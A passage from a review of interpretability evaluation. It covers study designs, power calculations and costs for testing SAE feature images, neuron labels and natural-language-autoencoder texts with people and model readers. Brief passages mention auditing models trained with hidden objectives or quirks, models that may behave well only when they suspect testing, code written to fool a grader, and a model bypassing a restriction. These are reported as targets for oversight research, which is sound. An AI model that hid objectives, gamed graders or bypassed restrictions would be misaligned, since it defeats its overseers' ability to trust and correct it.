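If people's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, about 25 people per group are enough to detect a 5-point difference between groups, and about 150 per group are enough to detect a 2-point difference. These figures assume 40 usable answers from each person, different people in each group, and one main comparison chosen in advance.

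Few researchers would pay to generate thousands of images for a 2-point benefit, so the larger study is worthwhile mainly because it makes a negative result informative. If B and A score the same with 25 people per group, the margin of error is about 3.3 points, so the images could still be moderately useful. With 150 per group, the margin is about 1.4 points, and it would be fair to conclude that the images add very little.

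### Why the units are a sample too

The formula accounts for random variation in which people take part, but not in which units are tested. Suppose all participants see the same 40 units, and the new images help a lot with six of them, all of which respond to textures. Recruiting more people would give a more precise estimate of the average benefit for these 40 units. But another team that draws 40 different units might find only one that responds to textures and see almost no benefit.

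If the benefit varies from feature to feature with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the difference between two groups is approximately:

√(2σ²/n + τ²/k)

Here k is the number of features, and both groups see the same ones. No published study of these images gives a value for τ, so the table assumes 10 points. It shows the power to detect a 2-point benefit with 150 people per group and a spread of 6 points between people:

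| Features tested | Answers per feature in each group | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 150 | 21% |
| 84 | 71 | 34% |
| 200 | 30 | 52% |
| 600 | 10 | 70% |
| 1,500 | 4 | 77% |

Every row has 6,000 answers per group, so participants cost the same. A study with 150 people per group and 40 features would probably miss a real 2-point benefit. Spreading the same number of answers over 1,500 features brings the power close to 80%, and increasing each group to 165 people raises it to 80%.

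The analysis has to reflect this too. One suitable model gives the chance of a correct answer as:

log(P / (1 − P)) = group effect + person effect + feature effect + (group × feature) effect

The person and feature effects are random, so the model treats these people and features as draws from larger populations. The last term lets the new images help with some features and not others. Without it, the margin of error would apply only to the features in the study. The published margins for the uninformative-image control have this weakness, because they match margins calculated as if all the answers were independent.

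Four answers per feature in each group are too few to show which individual features the images helped with, but the study can still compare types of feature. Researchers could plan in advance to analyze features whose exemplars have no clear theme separately, because *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* suggests that images help most with these.

### What it would cost

Groups A, B and C need 165 people each. Group D can have just 50, which is plenty to detect the difference seen with earlier methods, where synthetic images alone scored 10 to 19 points below exemplars on this kind of task. The four groups total 545 people. If 82% pass the checks, the team has to recruit about 665, and paying them $2.95 each comes to about $1,960.

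| Version | People analyzed | People recruited | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test for a 5-point benefit, 25 per group | 100 | 122 | $360 |
| Full test for a 2-point benefit, spread of 6 points | 545 | 665 | $1,960 |
| Full test for a 2-point benefit, spread of 8 points | 917 | 1,118 | $3,300 |

These figures leave out the recruitment platform's fee, the researchers' time, the fifth group and the computing. The computing could be substantial because the full test needs new images for 1,500 features. With the 2017 method, Zimmermann and colleagues needed between two and 90 minutes on one graphics processor to make each batch of images, and they had to make several batches per unit to find good settings. A team with a slow method could test 600 features instead, but it would need about 210 people in each of the three main groups after exclusions, which would add roughly $490 in pay.

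A pilot with 20 or 30 people should come first, to set the difficulty and measure the spread, which has so far been assumed. The full test would still cost about as much as the covering task, on which Zimmermann and colleagues spent $1,989, including pilots and the repeat of the two-photograph task. Testing every unit of GoogLeNet in the same way would cost about $25,000. Paying participants is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a team that has already trained an SAE and generated thousands of images from it.

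## Designing a study of written explanations

A written explanation should correctly describe which inputs activate a unit and which don't, but most tests with people cover only the inputs that activate it most. Raters see these inputs and judge whether the explanation fits them, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe as perhaps the most common way to evaluate explanations of neurons. Raters in such a test can't notice that an explanation is too broad or that it ignores the unit's weaker activations.

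The unit in this invented example has the label "dog" but really responds to long fur:

| Photograph | Activation | Does "dog" fit? | Does "long fur" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan hound | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Collie | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Old English sheepdog | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Persian cat | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shetland pony | 3 | No | Yes |
| Greyhound | 0 | Yes | No |
| Bulldog | 0 | Yes | No |
| Truck | 0 | No | No |
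| Bowl of soup | 0 | No | No |
| Beach | 0 | No | No |

Raters who saw only the top three photographs would say that "dog" fits all of them, so the label would score 100%. They would not see the greyhound and the bulldog, which show that the label is too broad, or the cat and the pony, which show that it misses the weaker activations. "Long fur" and "animal" would also score 100%.

Oikarinen and colleagues show that this kind of test measures only recall:

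recall = active inputs that the label fits / all active inputs

Making a label vaguer never lowers its recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the label, because the new label still fits everything the original did. Precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, is biased toward narrow labels. For a unit that responds to pets, the labels "dog" and "cat" have the same perfect precision as "pet", even though each leaves out other pets.

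### Checking the score before using it

Oikarinen and colleagues developed two sanity checks for the formulas that researchers use to score labels. Both start with a unit and the concept that describes it best, with each input marked yes or no for whether the concept is present. The missing labels test changes a random half of the yeses to no, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random yeses until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good formula should give a lower score after either change.

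They ran the checks on real units from vision and language models, and on idealized units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units in every test. Only five of the 18 scores passed. Here are the results on real units for seven of the 18:

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Success at finding known labels |
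|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% of units | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

The last column comes from a separate test on units whose correct label is known, such as output units. A score would get 1 if it rated every correct pairing of unit and label above every incorrect one.

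Balanced accuracy is the usual summary for detection and fuzzing, but it can be almost perfect even when the feature is inactive on half the passages its label fits. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label fits all of those passages plus an equal number of others. Using the label to classify passages gives the right answer for 100% of the active ones and 99.9% of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 99.95%. Intersection over union is the number of passages where the feature is active and the label fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. For this label, it is 50%.

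AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one. Oikarinen and colleagues say the two-photograph task approximately measures AUC, so a study that tests labels with this task could also fail to detect those that are too broad. Correlation detects such labels when researchers calculate it on all inputs, but not when half of the sample comes from the most strongly activating inputs, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's early work on language models.

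Errors in real labels aren't random, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories. They present the two checks as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes both could still have other faults.

### Measuring correlation with crowd workers

Correlation did best at finding known labels. For a unit with activation aᵢ on input i, and a concept with cᵢ = 1 if it is present and 0 if not, the formula is:

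ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each list, and N is the number of inputs. In the example above, ρ is 0.50 for "dog" and 0.88 for "long fur", so it distinguishes two labels that both scored 100% on the top exemplars.

Checking a label is expensive because someone has to say, for each input, whether the concept is present. At $0.004 per answer, having three people check each of the 50,000 photographs in a standard ImageNet collection would cost $600 per label. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen et al., 2026) reduced this to $2.16 by choosing photographs more carefully and combining the answers better.

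A random sample of 180 photographs would probably not include even one of the 50 that show an Afghan hound. The group therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, guesses how likely the concept is to be present in each photograph. A program then draws photograph i with probability:

qᵢ = 0.8 sᵢ + 0.2 / N

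Here sᵢ is proportional to how much the photograph would contribute to the correlation if SigLIP's guess were right. Each answer gets a weight of (1/N) / qᵢ, so photographs that were more likely to be selected count for less. The 0.2 keeps every weight at 5 or below. It also makes about 36 of the 180 photographs a plain random sample, which gives people some chance to find examples that SigLIP missed.

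The second problem is that crowd workers make mistakes, at a rate the group estimated at 23%. When a concept is rare, even a few false yeses can outnumber the true ones. The group used Bayes' rule to combine the answers. If y people say yes and n say no, the probability that the concept is present is:

P = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀), where L₁ = 0.77ʸ × 0.23ⁿ and L₀ = 0.23ʸ × 0.77ⁿ

Here π is the prior, the probability before anyone answers. With a fixed prior of 0.05 and two yeses out of three:

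P = (0.05 × 0.136) / (0.05 × 0.136 + 0.95 × 0.041) ≈ 0.15

A majority vote would have recorded the concept as present, but Bayes' rule gives it only a 15% chance, because the concept is rare and the two yeses are more likely to be mistakes. The group's preferred version takes the prior from SigLIP instead. If that prior is 60%, the same three answers give a probability of 83%.

According to the final paper, importance sampling cuts the number of photographs needed by a factor of about 13, and Bayes' rule cuts the number of raters by a factor of about 3. Together they reduced the study's estimated cost from about $90,000 to $2,160. Earlier versions give different figures. A 2025 poster by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reports a reduction from $45,000 to $800, so anyone who cites the savings should take both costs from the same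 version.

### Five ways of describing a neuron

The group used this procedure to compare five description methods on 100 randomly chosen neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA rely on language models, and the other three choose from lists of concepts. Linear Explanations could use only one concept per neuron in this comparison. Three people judged each of 180 photographs for every pairing of neuron and description.

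The table shows average correlations with the real activations. "SigLIP alone" is an automated score that uses no human answers, and for most methods it was calculated on more neurons.

| Method | ResNet-50: SigLIP alone | People, SigLIP prior | People, fixed prior | ViT-B/16: SigLIP alone | People, SigLIP prior | People, fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
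| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The group thinks this is because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations, not just the highest. Neither method based on language models beat the simpler ones overall, although MAIA cost $65 to describe the ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for the ViT-B/16 ones. The group found that descriptions from these two methods were often too specific and varied more in quality. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity".

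Describe-and-Dissect was run with Llama 3.1 8B and MAIA with GPT-4o, both well behind current language models. Newer models might write better descriptions, but a stronger model given only the top exemplars would still have little information about the weaker activations.

Even the best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2, although a few units in ViT-B/16 had descriptions that scored above 0.5. One of those units seems to respond only to mountain goats. Polysemantic neurons may partly explain the low correlations.

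The study moves these five methods from an open grade to level 3, because people applied each description to new photographs and the researchers compared their answers with real activations. The study did not include FALCON, so its grade is still open. The researchers had helped develop three of the five methods, including the winner. They also had no placebo group, although giving each of the 200 neurons a description written for another neuron would have cost only $432.

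### Whether people and SigLIP agree

In a 2025 draft of the study, the group concluded that the automated score was reliable because it ranked the methods in the same order as the human results did. The draft's data only partly support this. When the group combined people's answers without the SigLIP prior, Describe-and-Dissect came second on ResNet-50, but it came fourth on the automated score.

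The final version has more answers per neuron, and in it Describe-and-Dissect drops to third, almost level with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The disagreement is clearer on ViT-B/16. With the SigLIP prior, people's answers put all five methods in the same order as SigLIP alone. With the fixed prior, the order of the bottom three is reversed. The differences among those three are small enough to be chance, so this isn't evidence that SigLIP ranked them wrongly. But the agreement on their order came from using SigLIP in both scores.

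Besides using SigLIP for the prior, the group used it to choose which five methods to test and which photographs people would see. The winning version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to find its concepts. Another version, which uses labeled data instead, scored 0.179 on ResNet-50 in the automated comparison, lower than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. SigLIP may help the method find better concepts, but using it in the evaluation may also favor concepts found with SigLIP.

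With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations leads the other four methods on both networks, and its lead is statistically significant over all of them except CLIP-Dissect. The safest reading is that Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect are the best candidates and the order of the other three is unknown.

A new study could avoid SigLIP almost entirely. The group also tried drawing photographs in proportion to the square of the unit's activation, which requires no second model. This was less efficient than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling. They found that using people's answers with a fixed prior is the most accurate option when there are more than about 1,000 answers per description. With 340 photographs and three raters, that would cost $4.08 per description, or $4,080 for a study of the same size. Researchers who want to test whether an automated score can replace people should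 pay the extra, because otherwise the score helps produce the human results meant to check it.

Better raters would help too. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement among crowd workers was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. When people rated photographs for the ten neurons in a pilot, agreement was 0.40 among crowd workers and 0.77 among three members of the group.

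### A test with medical experts

Descriptions of specialized features need readers who understand them. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the text representations used by a medical search system and had a language model describe each feature. According to one description, the feature reacts to text about "bone tissue, bone regeneration, bone remodeling, and bone cells".

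Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with a passage of text. They rated how likely the feature was to be active on the passage, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). The feature was active on 15 of the passages and inactive on the other 15. The experts' average ratings had an AUROC of 0.92, which is another name for the AUC in the sanity checks. This means the active passage was rated higher in about 207 of the 225 possible pairs of one active and one inactive passage. The averages classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and all three mistakes were active passages that the experts rated too low.

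This is a real prediction task with suitable readers, which is rare for language features. But Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, and the experts would probably have done much worse on typical features. In the SAE they describe in most detail, 2,379 features had enough data to score, so 60 would be the top 2.5%. A language model's predictions on a similar task across that SAE's features had an average correlation of 0.44 with the truth, compared with 0.81 for the experts on their selected features.

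The inactive passages may also have been easy to reject. A passage counted as inactive if the feature did not respond to it, so the passage paired with the bone description could have been about migraine. A much vaguer description, such as "the skeleton and joints", would then have worked equally well. The extra labels test revealed the same weakness in AUC. Averaging five experts also hides individual mistakes, so one doctor reading alone would probably score lower. With only 30 passages, 27 correct answers are consistent with a true rate from about 74% to 97%.

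A stronger version would draw features at random from the whole SAE and report each expert's score separately. Half of the inactive passages should be near misses, which contain words from the description but don't activate the feature. For the bone feature, a near miss might be a passage about bone cancer.

The study should also compare descriptions with explanations that are easier to produce. In Bouchacourt and Brison's automated test, a language model did as well with a list of the most distinctive words in the top exemplars (a correlation of 0.439) as with the written descriptions (0.440). It did worse with the exemplars themselves (0.308), though people may use exemplars better than this small model did. If people do as well with the word list as with the descriptions, there would be little reason to have a language model write descriptions of these features, since the list takes only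 a simple count to produce.

### Testing texts that describe a single activation

A text from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation, so researchers can't calculate a correlation across inputs for it. They also can't reword the text afterwards, as they can with an SAE label, because the text is itself the code that the NLA's second model reads, as Šekrst and Geld point out.

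Asking people whether NLA texts seem convincing would be especially uninformative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the texts "read as plausible interpretations of model internals", but the warm start trained the verbalizer to write that way. A better study would ask people to match texts to passages and then judge specific claims. Researchers should choose the passages and positions at random and run the NLA once on each before anyone reads the results.

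In the matching task, participants read one NLA text and four passages, each cut off where the researchers recorded an activation, and pick the passage that the text describes. All four passages should be on the same topic. Otherwise participants could choose correctly from the gist alone, as a language model probably did when Lek and colleagues had it pick a text's continuation. As a placebo, some questions use an NLA text from a fifth passage on the same topic. One of the four options still counts as correct, and participants should pick it about 25% of the time by chance.

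A good matching score would show that people can identify the activation from the text, but not that the text is accurate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that explanations of activations can be incomplete as well as inaccurate, so the second task has to test for both.

In this task, participants see only the second half of a passage and judge claims about the first half, which the model had also read. For example, the visible half of a letter might read: "I sleep during the day, so please don't ring before four. Could you send someone to look at the". The hidden half mentions the writer's night shifts at a hospital and the mold in her bedroom. The NLA text describes a hospital worker complaining about a flat on Harrow Road. Participants would judge four types of claim:

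| Type | Example | True? | In the NLA text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The writer works in a hospital | Yes | Yes |
| Invention | The flat is on Harrow Road | No | Yes |
| Omission | There is mold in the bedroom | Yes | No |
| Control | The writer has a dog | No | No |

Participants give the probability that each claim is true, from 0% to 100%, and an answer of 50% or more counts as "true". With equal numbers of each type of claim, someone who believes everything in the NLA text and nothing else will be right half the time, no better than guessing. To do better, they need to recognize some of the false claims in the text or infer some of the true ones it leaves out.

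Everyone judges the same claims, but the four groups see different things:

| Group | What participants see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The visible half | What people can work out alone |
| NLA | The visible half and the NLA text | The explanation under test |
| Placebo | The visible half and an NLA text from another passage on the topic | The effect of any fluent text |
| Guess | The visible half and a similar text by a language model that saw only that half | What a model can infer without the activation |

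The last group is there because *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what a model could get from the input alone. A language model might guess from the visible half of the letter that the writer works nights in a hospital. If people do as well with that guess as with the NLA text, the activation has not helped them.

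The main comparison is between the NLA group and the context group, because placebo texts can mislead people. The placebo group is still useful as a floor. Dingeto set a floor for reconstructions by measuring their similarity to the wrong activations and treating that as zero. For people, the equivalent measure is the gain over the placebo group divided by the largest possible gain. If the NLA group gets 66% right and the placebo group 58%, the NLA text closed 19% of the gap between the placebo score and a perfect score.

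### Confidence and invented details

Researchers can also use the probabilities to check whether NLA texts make people too confident. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − t)², where p is the stated probability and t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A participant who is 90% sure of the false claim that the flat is on Harrow Road scores 0.81 for it. Researchers should compare how strongly the NLA and context groups believe the inventions. If the NLA group believes them much more strongly, the text has misled people in a way that a gain in overall accuracy could hide.

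Equal numbers of true and false claims make the task efficient, but they don't reflect what readers of real NLA texts would face. Suppose participants accept 90% of the discoveries and 70% of the inventions. In the study, 56% of the NLA claims they accept would be true. If only a fifth of the claims in ordinary NLA texts are true, the share would be:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 24%

The paper should report both figures. Importance sampling requires the same kind of correction, because there too researchers deliberately collect more of the rare and informative cases.

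Hiding half of a passage is artificial, since an auditor would normally have the whole text. A smaller set of questions should therefore ask about facts that are on record but not stated in the text. People could take the native-language test that Bazzani and Mossing gave to Qwen3-8B. They would read a whole English essay, with or without four NLA texts, and choose the writer's native language from nine options. Any gain from the NLA texts would then be beyond what a careful reader could learn from the essay alone.

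Neither set of questions covers a model's plans or suspicions. Researchers can check claims about plans against what the model writes next, but to check claims about suspicions they need a model in which they have planted the answer.

### Size and cost

An NLA text of 500 tokens is about 375 words long. A participant might take four minutes to read it along with half a passage and judge eight claims, so 12 passages could take 48 minutes. At $12 an hour, that would cost $9.60 per person.

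The formula from the study of visual explanations also applies here, with passages in place of features. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and the benefit of the NLA text has a standard deviation of 20 points across passages, a study with 300 passages and 70 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit. Both standard deviations are guesses, so a pilot should estimate them before the main study.

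| Part | People analyzed | People recruited | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging claims, four groups | 280 | 342 | $3,280 |
| Matching, 15 questions each | 50 | 61 | $550 |
| Optional fifth group with reading advice | 70 | 86 | $830 |

The optional group would see the NLA text with a page of the developers' advice, such as trusting themes more than names. If this group rejects more inventions than the ordinary NLA group without rejecting more discoveries, the advice works and should accompany every NLA text. The recruitment figures assume that 82% of participants pass the checks and leave out platform fees and the essay questions.

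Preparing the claims would take more work than recruiting people. Two claims of each type for 300 passages makes 2,400 claims to write and check. If two people each spend a minute checking every claim, the checking alone will take 80 hours. A language model can extract claims from the NLA texts, but someone who has read the passage and not the NLA text should write the omissions, so that the NLA text doesn't influence which facts they choose. Some NLA texts will contain no true claims about the hidden half. Those passages should stay in the study with fewer claims, because dropping them would remove the cases where the NLA did worst.

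## Testing whether an explanation helps someone do a job

The tests in the last two sections measure whether people can use an explanation to predict a unit's activation or to tell true claims from false ones. Engineers and auditors usually want to do more, such as find the cause of a fault or forecast what a model will do next. An explanation that does well on the tests may not help with these jobs.

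Suppose an image network confuses two species of sparrow, and an engineer has a perfect explanation of its branch unit. The explanation is useful only if the unit is active on the photographs the network gets wrong, its activation changes the network's answer, and the engineer can correct the problem. For example, if most training photographs of one species were taken in winter, the network might treat bare branches as evidence for that species, and the engineer could add summer photographs. But the fault may just as well involve one of the other 12,287 features, which the explanation doesn't cover.

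Measured performance on a job is level 4 evidence. None of the methods graded earlier has reached that level, and the few studies that come close have small samples, no control group or no human participants.

### Why ratings do not settle the question

Asking people whether an explanation is useful would take much less work than testing whether it helps them do a job. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, July 2026) reports ratings of this kind for a system that answers questions about a network's parts, such as which filters respond to dogs. Fifteen people gave 612 ratings, with scores above 4 out of 5. Usefulness was one of the seven qualities in the rating scheme. Chouman and colleagues describe the results as consistent across levels of expertise.

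Even a clear difference between beginners' and experts' ratings would be hard to interpret. If beginners rated the explanations higher, they might have learned more from them, which would count in the method's favor, or the experts might have noticed gaps that the beginners missed, which would count against it. Ratings alone can't distinguish these possibilities. The average also depends on who takes part. If beginners gave 4.6 and experts 4.0, a team could raise its average from 4.3 to 4.5 without changing the explanations, by recruiting five beginners for every expert instead of equal numbers. However, Chouman and colleagues use the ratings only as a sanity check and rest their main claims on other experiments.

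People who use explanations at work can't easily tell how good those explanations are either. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty-six said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 15, including at least seven of those 26, did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want studies to measure performance on a task, not whether users find an explanation plausible or satisfying.

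### Predicting the effect of an edit

The most thorough recent test of usefulness had language models as its readers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, published in August, asked whether three tools help an agent predict how a change to a prompt will affect a model's behavior. Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds the behaviors and measures the answers:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts are real conversations with chatbots.
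2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behavior.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline drops the weak cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing a function with the parameters "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake, since Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

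Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the investigating agent chose to try. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that did not recur.

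A separate agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then read a transcript and one claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the transcript. In each of the other conditions, it could also consult one tool up to five times. The activation oracle answered questions about a chosen stretch of the transcript. The NLA described the activations at up to 32 positions per call, and the SAE listed the 15 most active features at each position with their labels. The agent could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment.

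The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with models from two other companies as the predicting agent.

| Predicting agent | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
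| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any agent, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The tools did not help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. When the team varied the number of calls and positions for Opus, the difference from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The team also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

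### Why the tools did not help

The tools did influence the agents' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it did not. More than 80% of these changes were from predicting an effect to predicting none. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, which works out to an overall drop from about 73.5% to 71.5%.

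In one harmful case, a user asked what kinds of goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA texts described the model as coming up with examples of famous streamers. This was believable because xqc is a famous streamer, but it led the agent to predict wrongly that changing the default would make no difference.

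The main problem was that the tools' output rarely connected causes to effects. It usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, the NLA texts stated the causal link for only three. Weaker hints appeared more often for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but adding these hints to the transcript-based predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

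Tools of all three kinds had helped in earlier auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a quirk and hide it. This narrow training often leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. An agent can find the quirk by looking for content that appears in the tool's output but not in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behavior is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. Karvonen and colleagues do not determine whether activations lack the causal information, current tools fail to extract it, or the agents needed better instructions.

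They also reexamined the best practical evidence for NLAs, in which Anthropic's researchers used an NLA to trace a model's switches into other languages to half-translated training examples. Karvonen and colleagues described this behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. Opus 4.1 gave the right answer within its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 6 of 10. Three other cases from the NLA paper gave similar results. The researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have unintentionally included telling details, and a guess alone is a weaker reason to search the training data than one supported by an NLA. Still, the NLA may have contributed less than the original account suggests.

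In their summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues caution that predicting an edit's effect has no value in itself, because anyone with access to the model can run the edit. They use the task as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. They also note that most of the behaviors in the study were simple, and that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, might be easier to recognize in the activations.

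Another difference is that system cards often use these tools to support statements about what a model believed, rather than about what would have changed its behavior. But such statements often imply a prediction about behavior. For example, readers who are told that a model bypassed a restriction because it thought doing so was legitimate will be reassured only if they also think it would otherwise have obeyed. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive for now. They add that system cards should separate what the tools revealed from what readers could have learned from the transcript alone.

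*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* is a version of the study posted on a discussion forum. In a comment there, a co-author (apparently Samuel Marks) calls this a fair test and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. However, he had expected them to help most with questions that researchers can't answer by changing the prompt. For example, researchers would struggle to build a realistic test that gives a model the chance to kill someone.

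The team also trained models on CHIVE's data. Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model, after training on claims about their own behavior, predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus did. Another model trained on the same claims did equally well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. The team also trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behavior. These explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

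All of these readers were models, so the result for people is still unknown. Human auditors may get less from a transcript than Opus does, in which case a tool could help them more. But they also read far more slowly, and one NLA call covering 32 positions could return about 12,000 words.

### Studies of people at work

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic came closest to a level 4 test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Agents later played a game based on this exercise with an NLA. In the original, four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams worked out its hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke bad behavior and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data. The results show that skilled people can find a planted fault when SAEs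 are among their tools. But no team had everything except the SAEs, so we can't tell how much the SAEs contributed.

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers correct mistakes by CLIP, the model that matches images with text. In one task, words placed over a photograph had caused the mistake. In the other, CLIP chose a lower-status job when the person in the picture was a woman instead of a man. Participants first saw which SAE features had contributed most to CLIP's answer, with a label and example images for each. They then got a slider that changed a feature's activation a:

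a_new = a(1 + m)

Moving the slider to m = −1 removes the feature, and moving it to m = 1 doubles its activation.

All eight people corrected the mistakes in both tasks, averaging about two attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. However, one of them fixed the first mistake by trying sliders until the answer changed, without recognizing the fault or finding the feature responsible. Succeeding at a job therefore doesn't prove that someone understood the explanation. Testing people with a placebo version of the tool, with the labels and images shuffled among the features, would show how often trial and error is enough.

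Both faults were also easy to guess from the photographs, and one participant asked for a task they could not figure out on their own. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect success rate leaves no room to measure differences, and that everyone did the tasks in the same order. The interviews are more informative about what people looked at. Seven of the eight participants valued the example images, four found the written labels confusing, and only one correctly understood what the slider did.

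*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized comparison that measured learning rather than job performance. PatchLens is a website that lets people without technical training use two research techniques, the logit lens and activation patching. The logit lens translates the activation at each layer into the words it comes closest to. Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt to another to see whether the model's answer changes. Of 61 people with no formal background in AI, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, a website that teaches how language models are built. Everyone then answered 13 questions about how these models produce text.

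PatchLens users got 7.4 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 questions in favor of Transformer Explainer to 0.3 in favor of PatchLens. Lincroft and colleagues report that the study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more, and they don't claim that either tool is better or that the two are equal. The data do rule out a large advantage for PatchLens.

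PatchLens users scored lower but rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30, although this difference could also be chance. They reported less mental effort, and 21 of the 32 wrote their own prompts from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. A study that measured only effort, activity and self-rated understanding would have favored PatchLens.

The test may have been slightly unfair to PatchLens. One question depended on the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer teaches, and excluding that question cut the gap from 1.2 questions to 0.9. A trial of NLAs could be unfair in a similar way if its questions borrowed phrases from the NLA texts. PatchLens shows activations as words but doesn't explain individual units, so the study isn't evidence for or against feature labels or NLAs.

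### Who owes a test with people

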